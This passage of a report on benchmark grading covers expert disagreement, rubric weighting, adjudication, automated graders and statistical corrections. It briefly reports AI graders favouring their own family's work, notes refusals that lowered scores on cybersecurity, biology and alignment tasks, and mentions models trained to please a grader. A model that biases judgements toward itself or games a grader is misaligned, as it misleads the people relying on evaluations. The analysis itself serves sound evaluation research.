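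The psychiatrists had such a session and still disagreed. How much it helped is unknown because the study had no comparison group without a session. Jafari and colleagues doubt that a longer session would be better, because experts who talk for long enough may begin to conform, and their agreement would then reflect the group's habits.

An evaluator can test whether a calibration session changed what is measured by having experts who did not attend grade some of the same deliverables. If the session made attendees agree more with each other but not with the outside experts, it probably created a convention that only attendees share. If it also made them agree more with the outside experts, it probably removed mistakes.

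Some disagreement comes from missing information, which graders can't get by talking to each other. Expert B had to picture the person receiving each answer and told the interviewer, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Telling all three psychiatrists the user's age, history and support network might have brought their scores closer without changing anyone's standards. But it would also narrow what the scores measure to how well an answer suits that particular user, whereas a public chatbot often has to answer without knowing any of this.

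### What a rubric settles

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones. In PRBench, the benchmark of legal and financial questions, each question has 10 to 30 criteria, and a grader decides only whether the answer meets each one. Criteria with positive weights, up to +10, describe what a good answer should contain. Those with negative weights, down to −10, describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The score for an answer is

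score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

The expert who wrote the question also writes the criteria and sets the weights, and a second expert reviews and edits the work.

In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, Akyürek and colleagues compared several AI models with two experts to choose an automated grader. The experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. They agreed with each other on 79.6% of the individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about half the criteria by chance (own calculation). GDPval's graders agreed less often, at 71%, with a kappa of roughly 0.42. The tasks and graders also differed, so the rubric may not be the only reason for the difference.

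Even so, the experts gave different verdicts on one criterion in five, although under the guidelines most readers should agree on each criterion. On an answer with 16 equally weighted criteria, two such experts would differ on about three. Their scores would typically be about 9 points apart if each difference was equally likely to go either way, and 20 points apart if the same expert was always stricter (own calculation).

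Akyürek and colleagues also asked experts who had not written the task whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. These experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. At that rate, a question with 16 criteria would have about one contested criterion on average, and about 63% of such questions would have at least one (own calculation, assuming objections are spread independently). Because the experts were judging existing criteria, their endorsement doesn't establish that another expert would have thought of the same ones or given them the same weights.

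The weights in a rubric can decide which answer is rated better. Suppose a client asks a lawyer about a lease and there are two possible answers. Both state the law correctly, but only the first warns about a filing deadline and only the second is easy for the client to follow. Two rubrics with the same three criteria can rank these answers differently if one gives more weight to the warning and the other to clarity (own example).

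| Criterion | First author's weight | Second author's weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the law correctly | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about the deadline | 6 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Is easy for the client to follow | 2 | 7 | No | Yes |
| **Score with the first author's weights** | | | **89%** | **67%** |
| **Score with the second author's weights** | | | **63%** | **89%** |

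Even if graders agreed completely about which criteria each answer meets, the winner would still depend on who wrote the rubric. The two rubric authors still disagree, but the agreement rate no longer reflects this because only one of them sets the weights.

The same would happen with the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries. All three could easily agree on whether an answer states that it comes from an AI. Expert C would presumably give that criterion a weight of +10, and Expert A might leave it out.

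Rubric authors also make judgements when they decide what counts as meeting a criterion. One PRBench question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. A criterion worth +10 requires at least three numerical early-warning triggers, though another banker might have asked for two. An answer with three mediocre triggers gets full credit on this criterion, while one with two excellent triggers gets none.

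Rubrics hide disagreement, but they also prevent some real mistakes, because a grader with a checklist is less likely to overlook the filing deadline. Publishing the weights also shows the author's priorities. Scale AI has released PRBench's criteria, so a law firm that cares more about readability can change the weights and recalculate the scores. It can't do this with an overall verdict, because the grader hasn't stated how much readability counted.

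An evaluator could estimate how much disagreement has shifted from graders to rubric writers by having several experts independently write rubrics for the same tasks. If an answer gets similar scores under each rubric, it matters little who writes the rubric. If the scores vary widely, high agreement on individual criteria gives false confidence. The test would be expensive, but 20 or 30 tasks might be enough for a rough estimate.

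### Talking until everyone agrees

Graders can also discuss each disputed deliverable. In an open discussion, the most senior or confident person may prevail regardless of the evidence. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this by having experts give their verdicts and reasons separately. A coordinator then circulates these without names, and the experts revise their verdicts over one or more further rounds.

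Discussion works best when a question has a fairly definite answer that one person alone might miss. One example is the rating task in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which uses 18 scales to rate how much each test question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs. Written descriptions and three example questions define each level from 0 to 5 or above. An AI model does the rating at scale, and the researchers judge the clarity of the scales partly by how well its ratings match people's. If one person rates a puzzle too low because they overlooked a step, hearing the others' reasons should correct the mistake, so the group's consensus is a better reference than any one person's first attempt.

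Discussing whether an AI model should always identify itself is different because no expert has overlooked anything. Expert C could give way, but the final score would then reflect who was most willing to compromise. Jafari and colleagues warn that this produces a false consensus.

High agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence of reliability, because the discussion was meant to produce agreement. Evaluators should publish the first verdicts along with the final ones. Another round, at 20 minutes per verdict, would add 660 hours for each model in GDPval (own calculation, using 1,980 verdicts per model).

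### Asking a senior colleague

Adjudication takes fewer verdicts than having three people grade every comparison, because a third person looks only at the cases where two graders disagree. Suppose two graders each pick the worse deliverable 17.6% of the time, the error rate that would explain GDPval's agreement. They agree on 71% of comparisons and pass the other 29% to an adjudicator. If the adjudicator is no better than they are, the final verdicts are wrong about 8% of the time, the same as with a majority of three, but each comparison needs an average of 2.29 verdicts instead of three. An adjudicator who is wrong 5% of the time reduces the final error rate to about 4.5% (own calculation, assuming no ties and independent mistakes).

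When graders disagree about standards, the same arrangement gives the adjudicator a great deal of influence. Suppose the verdicts the two graders agree on are split evenly between the model and the professional. The model's win rate would then be 64.5% if the adjudicator sided with it in every dispute, and 35.5% if the adjudicator always sided with the professional (own calculation). Real adjudicators would be less one-sided, but the choice of adjudicator could easily matter more than the choice of tasks.

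### Weighting graders by their record

In 1979, Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a statistical method that estimates how reliable each grader is and gives more weight to the reliable ones, without needing an answer key. It begins with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates each grader's error rates against those answers, uses the error rates to recalculate the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

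This is possible because graders who are often right agree with each other more than graders who guess. Suppose graders A, B and C are right with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and let *x_AB* be twice the agreement rate of A and B, minus one. If mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, *x_AB* equals (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1), and the same holds for the other pairs. It follows that

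(2a − 1)² = (x_AB × x_AC) / x_BC

If A agrees with each of B and C 58% of the time, and B agrees with C 52% of the time, the three *x* values are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The right-hand side is 0.64, so 2*a* − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for B and for C.

If A prefers the model's deliverable while B and C prefer the professional's, and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the odds that A is right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1. The method therefore overrides the majority and gives the model's deliverable an 80% chance of being better (own example).

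This can improve accuracy without extra grading if the same people judge enough of the same work, but it assumes that graders make mistakes independently. Suppose B and C trained at the same firm and agree 90% of the time, while A agrees with each of them only 60% of the time. The formula rates B and C as 95% accurate and A as 61% accurate. When A disagrees with both, it gives A's verdict about a 0.5% chance of being right (own example). The method would treat A as unreliable even if A were the only one who had read a recent court ruling, or had a different but equally respectable idea of a good memo.

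### Publishing the whole spread

An evaluator can also publish the disagreement instead of trying to resolve it. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their framework before they start grading, then labelling their scores with it. A crisis hotline could look mainly at the scores of psychiatrists who put safety first, and a support service for immigrants could give more weight to those who emphasise culture. They also suggest sending the most disputed cases to a person for review instead of hiding the dispute in an average.

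This takes little extra grading time but requires more graders, because three verdicts per item can't show whether a third of the profession shares a dissenter's view or nobody else does. Stated frameworks may also be poor guides to what people do, so an evaluator should first check whether experts who name the same framework agree more with each other. Without a single headline figure, models are also harder to compare, and a company can quote the results from whichever group of experts rated its model highest.

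### Error to reduce or information to keep?

The case for reducing disagreement is that many disputed questions have answers. If two accountants disagree about whether a balance sheet reconciles, at least one is wrong, and a client who relies on the wrong one could be harmed. Professions have qualifying exams, guidelines and disciplinary bodies because they don't regard every member's opinion as equally good. Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may also have been avoidable. Their scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that they largely treated the two as the same question. Better instructions might have helped, but there would be no incentive to write them if every disagreement were attributed to differences in clinical framework.

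The case for keeping disagreement is that a profession can contain several defensible ways of working, and clients' needs differ. An answer that keeps repeating that it comes from an AI may prevent a lonely person from depending on it too much, but it may also drive away someone who has nowhere else to turn. If psychiatrists disagree about that answer, their disagreement is a useful warning that it will suit only some users. Forcing them to agree would discard that warning and make the evaluation look more certain than it is.

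These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different kinds of disagreement. An evaluator can often tell which kind is present by having two graders who disagree read each other's reasons. A grader who then changes their verdict because of a specific, checkable fact, such as a wrong total, had probably made a mistake. A grader who accepts the same facts but still disagrees about which deliverable is better probably has a different standard. If a grader changes their verdict without such a fact, the change shouldn't count as a corrected error, since the grader may only be deferring to the other.

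Disagreements of fact can be removed without changing what the evaluation measures. Once disagreements about standards are removed, however, the evaluation measures what one rubric author, adjudicator or group prefers instead of what professionals prefer. That may be the right measure for a firm with a house style, but it can't support a claim about the profession.

### Tasks with checkable results

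Some evaluators prefer tasks whose results can be checked. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), who work with SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, introduced a benchmark of such tasks, *GDPx*, on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. The SemiAnalysis leaderboard lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

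Kan and colleagues call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's best models. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, one complaint is that each GDPval task supplies every detail in the request, whereas real workers must find much of it themselves. In GDPx's finance example, the model must search about 2,000 files on a private equity deal. Another complaint is that GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

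That is the 70.8% Patwardhan and colleagues published. The criticism applies more to individual verdicts than to win rates, which average many verdicts.

According to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, GDPx uses pass-or-fail grading in some fields and a continuous score in others, and averages the results over three attempts with all 11 fields weighted equally. Graders don't choose the better of two deliverables. Readers can't tell from the kind of grading alone whether a program, an AI model or a person awards the marks.

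The published GDPx results compare 20 models only with one another, so there is apparently no human baseline. Without one, we can't tell how far the best model, at 12%, is from a professional. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that leading models seldom solve, and professionals might find them hard too. Mercor's accountants averaged only 37% on month-end closes, which nobody would have guessed from the models' scores. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. That result would mean something very different if people with eight hours and 2,000 files also scored close to zero than if they scored 80%.

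The scores also depend on more than ability, because a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters lowered the results of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

Designing the checks also requires judgement. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, runs tests on a model's code to determine whether it has solved a problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. OpenAI used software to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined them, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 flawed. Five experienced developers reviewed the same tasks and found 249 flawed.

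The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, barely more often than GDPval's graders did. Because both reviews found most of the tasks flawed, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of only about 0.26 (own calculation, assuming the 74% refers to the 286 tasks). The reviews covered the doubtful cases, so agreement over the whole benchmark would be higher. Still, with results checked by computer, the experts disagreed about the tests instead of the deliverables.

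Grading only checkable results also leaves out much of what clients pay professionals for. A program can check that a valuation is correct, but it can't easily assess whether the report would persuade an investment committee or the advice is wise. Akyürek and colleagues found that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete or unclear reasoning. Such work would get full marks on a test of the final figure, but a partner who had to sign it might send it back.

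In mental health, the results that matter most can be observed only much later. Expert A pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive today and delay their treatment for years. An evaluator could follow users over that time, but the model would be obsolete before the results came in. Until then, the only evidence about such an answer is the judgement of people like the three psychiatrists, who disagree about it.

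## Can an automated grader stand in for disagreeing experts?

When a deliverable's quality can only be settled by judgement, an AI model could judge it more cheaply than people do. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that each grading takes 109 minutes and costs $86. At that rate, GDPval's nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 for one model (own calculation; graders presumably speed up once they know a task). A developer who wants to test a new version every week can't repeat that each time. OpenAI therefore publicly released its automated grader, though not as a full substitute for experts.

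### Why agreement between experts is not a ceiling

The usual argument for an automated grader is that it agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their grader's 66% agreement with experts as only 5 points below the experts' 71% agreement with each other. But an automated grader can agree with experts considerably more often than they agree with each other, so a grader close to 71% may still be well below the highest possible score.

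A grader that always gives the majority verdict can agree with a random expert more often than two random experts agree with each other, because it never gives the minority verdict, while either of the two experts might. If a share *p* of experts prefers the model's deliverable, two random experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the grader agrees with a random expert with probability max(p, 1 − p). For example, if 80% of experts prefer the model's work, two experts agree 68% of the time, while the grader agrees with a random expert 80% of the time.

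For *p* of at least one half, the difference between the two probabilities is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is zero if the experts are unanimous or evenly split and positive otherwise. In a related result, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that, for verdicts in categories, the best possible automated grader by their measure is one that always gives the experts' majority verdict.

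The gap between GDPval's grader and the highest attainable agreement depends on why the experts disagree. The table uses the three patterns of disagreement discussed earlier, each of which produces 71% agreement between experts (own calculation, assuming a model at parity and no ties).

| Pattern of disagreement | Highest attainable agreement with an expert | Shortfall of GDPval's grader |
|---|---|---|
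| Experts miss the better deliverable 17.6% of the time on every task | 82% | 17 points |
| Experts' mistakes are concentrated in close comparisons | 79% | 13 points |
| Experts agree on clear-cut tasks and toss a coin on the rest | 71% | 5 points |

The first and last rows give the highest and lowest ceilings possible with 71% agreement. The 5-point gap is therefore the most favourable reading of GDPval's figures, and it is correct only if experts split evenly on every task they dispute.

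If we assume a constant error rate, we can also estimate how often the automated grader is wrong. If its mistakes are independent of the experts', 66% agreement implies that it picks the worse deliverable about 26% of the time, compared with 18% for an expert (own calculation). If it tends to make the same mistakes as experts, its true error rate is higher. Resnick and colleagues warn that assuming independence is generally unsafe, because a program may rely on different features from the ones people use.

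### How many experts a grader is worth

Rater equivalence is the number of people whose combined judgement matches a machine's. In a small example of how to calculate it, made up for this report, four experts and two automated graders judge the same four comparisons. M means that the model's work is better, and P means that the professional's is.

| Comparison | Experts' verdicts | Grader X | Grader Y |
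|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, M, M, M | M | M |
| 2 | M, M, M, P | M | M |
| 3 | M, P, P, P | P | M |
| 4 | P, P, P, P | P | P |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Score the automated grader against one expert at a time and average the results. Grader X agrees with all four experts on two comparisons and with three of the four on the others, so it scores 87.5%.
2. Score a single expert against the others in the same way. Experts always agree on comparisons 1 and 4, and half the possible pairs agree on 2 and 3, so one expert scores 75%.
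3. Combine several experts into a panel and score its verdict against an expert who is not on it. The majority of three experts scores 87.5%. A panel of two that tosses a coin when it is split scores 75%, no better than one expert.

Grader X is therefore worth three experts. Grader Y gives a different verdict on only one comparison, but its score falls to 75%, so it is worth one expert. The result is very unstable with so few comparisons, and a real study would need many more.

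The result also depends on how the evaluator combines the panel's verdicts. A crude method underrates the panel, which makes the machine look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues therefore developed a method that uses the verdicts collected so far to calculate the probability of each possible verdict from the next expert. They also note that a machine can beat a three-person panel overall and still do worse on some groups of items. An evaluator could therefore calculate rater equivalence separately for each company's models.

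Assuming a constant error rate, one GDPval expert agrees with another 71% of the time, the majority of three experts agrees with another expert 77% of the time, and the majority of five does so 80% of the time (own calculation). GDPval's automated grader agrees with an expert 66% of the time, less often than a single expert does. If experts instead choose at random on disputed tasks, a panel of any size agrees with another expert 71% of the time, which is still more often than the automated grader does.

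The automated grader for PRBench, which marks legal and financial answers against written criteria, does better. Akyürek and colleagues found that it agreed with experts on 80.2% of criteria, while experts agreed with each other on 79.6%. By this measure it performs about as well as one expert, though the ceiling for a grader's agreement with experts could be as high as 88% (own calculation). Its score may be slightly inflated, because Akyürek and colleagues chose the grader using the same sample. The task is also narrower than GDPval's, in which the grader has to open spreadsheets, slides and drawings and weigh all their qualities at once.

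### Testing whether a machine can replace an expert

An evaluator with only a small sample also needs to know whether a machine's good result might be luck. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues designed for this purpose, needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert. On each item, check whether that expert or the machine agrees better with the remaining experts.
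2. Calculate the share of items on which the machine does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the machine. Items on which they do equally well count towards both.
3. Test whether the machine's share is significantly larger than the expert's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the machine's lower cost, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts.
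4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 comparisons, the expert does better on 15, the machine does better on 10 and they tie on 75. The expert then does at least as well as the machine in 90% of comparisons, and the machine does at least as well as the expert in 85%. Because 85% is well above 70% (the expert's 90% minus 20 points), the machine wins with a statistically significant result, even though the expert did better more often (own example).

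These numbers are close to what GDPval's figures imply. With three graders and no ties, the gap between the two shares equals the gap between the two agreement rates, which is 5 points for GDPval. Its automated grader would therefore probably pass (own calculation), even though it may be wrong 26% of the time, compared with 18% for an expert. Passing a test with a margin this generous doesn't show that an automated grader is as good as an expert.

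Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two AI conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the most like GDPval's. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric.

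The test requires the same people to judge all the items, which is impossible in GDPval because accountants don't grade nurses' work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human verdicts each, replaces one of the three with the machine's verdict and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The machine passes if the test rules out, at the 5% significance level, a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

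GDPval's grader would probably fail this version. Replacing one of three experts with it would raise the average disagreement between pairs from 29.2% to 32.6%, or by about 12% (own calculation, assuming the balance between verdicts for the model and the professional stays the same). The two tests would give opposite results from the same agreement rates because they allow different losses of agreement. An evaluator should report the size of the loss as well as whether the grader passed.

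Omar and colleagues ran their test on 18 models and 20 datasets. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47%. One dataset of photographs also had correct answers, so the team could check whether the test picked accurate models. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test on pictures of animals and vehicles, where people were 94% accurate, but weaker evidence for the test on legal memos.

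The test also favors graders that agree with the majority. In simulations with two groups of people with different views, a machine that followed the larger group usually passed. An automated grader that always applied the standards of the most common school of psychiatry could pass without applying anyone else's. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when those differences matter.

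### Bias that more tasks cannot remove

An automated grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still give a badly wrong win rate. Suppose, in an example constructed for this report, that a model's work is better than the professionals' in half of comparisons, and that experts pick the worse deliverable 17.6% of the time, whether the model or a professional produced it. An automated grader makes mistakes equally often, but always in the model's favour. It picks the model's work every time that work is better, and 35.2% of the time when it is worse. This grader agrees with experts 71% of the time, the same rate at which they agree with each other, but it gives the model a win rate of about 68% when the experts give it 50%.

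Adding tasks would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer of 68%, because the grader's leaning affects every verdict. The 95% margin is about ±6 points with 220 tasks and would be ±0.6 with 22,000. Using one automated grader is like having a single person judge everything, so leanings can't cancel out as they partly do in a large group. Running the grader three times on each comparison evens out its inconsistency but not its leaning.

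Self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own work or that of related models, is a bias of this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed with experts less on capable OpenAI models, and they connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Experts also agree less with each other about capable models in general, which explains part of the drop. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from other companies, and the difficulty of grading capable models wouldn't explain that alone. Publishing each model's win rate from experts beside its win rate from the automated grader would show whether the grader's errors favoured those models, which agreement rates can't show.

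Other limitations affect particular occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader often couldn't grade them or was less likely to grade them reliably. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python code and processes sounds other than speech poorly. Three of the excluded tasks were for software developers, which left only two of that occupation's five. The 66% agreement rate therefore covers only the tasks that the grader handles best.

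There is also evidence that automated comparisons can rank models soundly. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that model rankings from pairwise comparisons strongly agree with rankings by accuracy on tasks with known answers. Such rankings can be right even if the judge favours every model over people, but that bias would still distort a claim that a model matches human experts. The grader also has something definite to recognise when a task has a known answer, which it lacks when choosing between two brochures.

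### What GDPval-AA measures

GDPval-AA, the leaderboard that ranks models against each other on OpenAI's tasks, has completely replaced human graders with automated ones. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an early version used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a panel of judges.

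Artificial Analysis uses a panel of AI judges for AA-Briefcase, a related test of office work. One of three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash, decides each pairwise comparison. Artificial Analysis says this reduces bias towards models from the judge's own family. Each judge's bias affects only the comparisons it decides. Suppose one judge picks its own family's work 12 percentage points too often and decides a third of the comparisons. Its bias then adds 4 points to the overall result. Splitting the comparisons doesn't reduce a preference that all three judges share, such as for longer reports.

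On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Meta's Muse Wonder Full by 9 points. If GDPval-AA used the same three judges, Claude would have a judge from its own family in a third of comparisons, and Muse would never have one. A Claude judge that picked Claude's work just 4 percentage points too often could account for roughly the whole lead (own calculation). Even without such a bias, the published margins of about ±26 points make the order uncertain.

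None of the 15 highest entries on the leaderboard is a human professional, and the scale is anchored to another model, so the ratings can't be converted into win rates against experts.

An earlier version apparently did include a human reference point. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reported that the June 2026 update set human performance at 1000, and that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, criticised the use of AI judges and the unclear human rating. The current leaderboard doesn't establish whether professionals still stand at 1000. If they did, the usual chess formula would have Claude Opus 5.5, at 1866, beating them in more than 99% of comparisons (own calculation). Even then, the figure would depend on AI judges treating human and AI work alike and on the formula holding across a gap of 866 points. A direct comparison by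 experts would need neither assumption.

### Correcting machine verdicts with a small human sample

An evaluator can use an automated grader without trusting it completely. In prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the automated grader grades everything and people grade a random sample. The evaluator uses the difference between the two sets of grades on that sample to estimate the automated grader's bias, then subtracts it.

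Suppose an automated grader judges all 1,320 GDPval tasks and experts judge a random 220 of them, with one verdict per task. On the sample, experts give the model a win rate of 50% and the machine gives it 59%. On the other 1,100 tasks, the machine gives it 60%. The machine is too generous by about 9 points, so the corrected win rate is 60 − 9 = 51%. The same calculation can be written as

estimate = H + λ(M_rest − M_sample)

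where *H* is the experts' win rate on the sample, *M_rest* and *M_sample* are the machine's win rates on the other tasks and on the sample, and λ is 1. Written this way, the formula shows what the machine contributes. Its verdicts indicate whether the sample happened to contain unusually hard or easy tasks for the model, and the estimate moves up or down accordingly. A later version of the method chooses λ from the data, giving less weight to machines that agree poorly with people.

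The table shows the results if the machine agrees with experts 66% of the time, as GDPval's grader does (own example).

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, 1,320 tasks | 60% | ±2.6 |
| Experts alone, 220 tasks | 50% | ±6.6 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 51% | ±8.2 |
| Correction with the best λ, about 0.27 | 50% | ±6.3 |

Using the machine alone gives the narrowest margin, but that margin doesn't include the machine's bias. Full correction removes the bias but gives a wider margin than using expert verdicts alone, because a machine that disagrees with experts a third of the time adds more noise than information. For a model near parity, full correction narrows the margin only if the machine agrees with individual experts more than about 75% of the time. With the best λ, an unlimited number of verdicts from this machine would narrow the margin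 only as much as collecting about 11% more expert verdicts. A machine with 82% agreement would narrow it as much as collecting roughly 75% more (own calculation).

GDPval's grader would therefore save little expert time in measuring an accurate win rate against professionals. A grader with PRBench's agreement rate would save a useful amount, at least where the experts' verdicts are similarly balanced.

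The experts have to grade a random sample of comparisons, since a correction based on easy ones may be wrong for hard ones. Each model also needs a new sample, because a correction of 9 points for one model may be far too small for the next, especially if the newer model comes from the same family as the grader or was trained to get high scores from it. Because the method corrects the automated grader towards the experts' verdicts, it keeps any bias the experts share.
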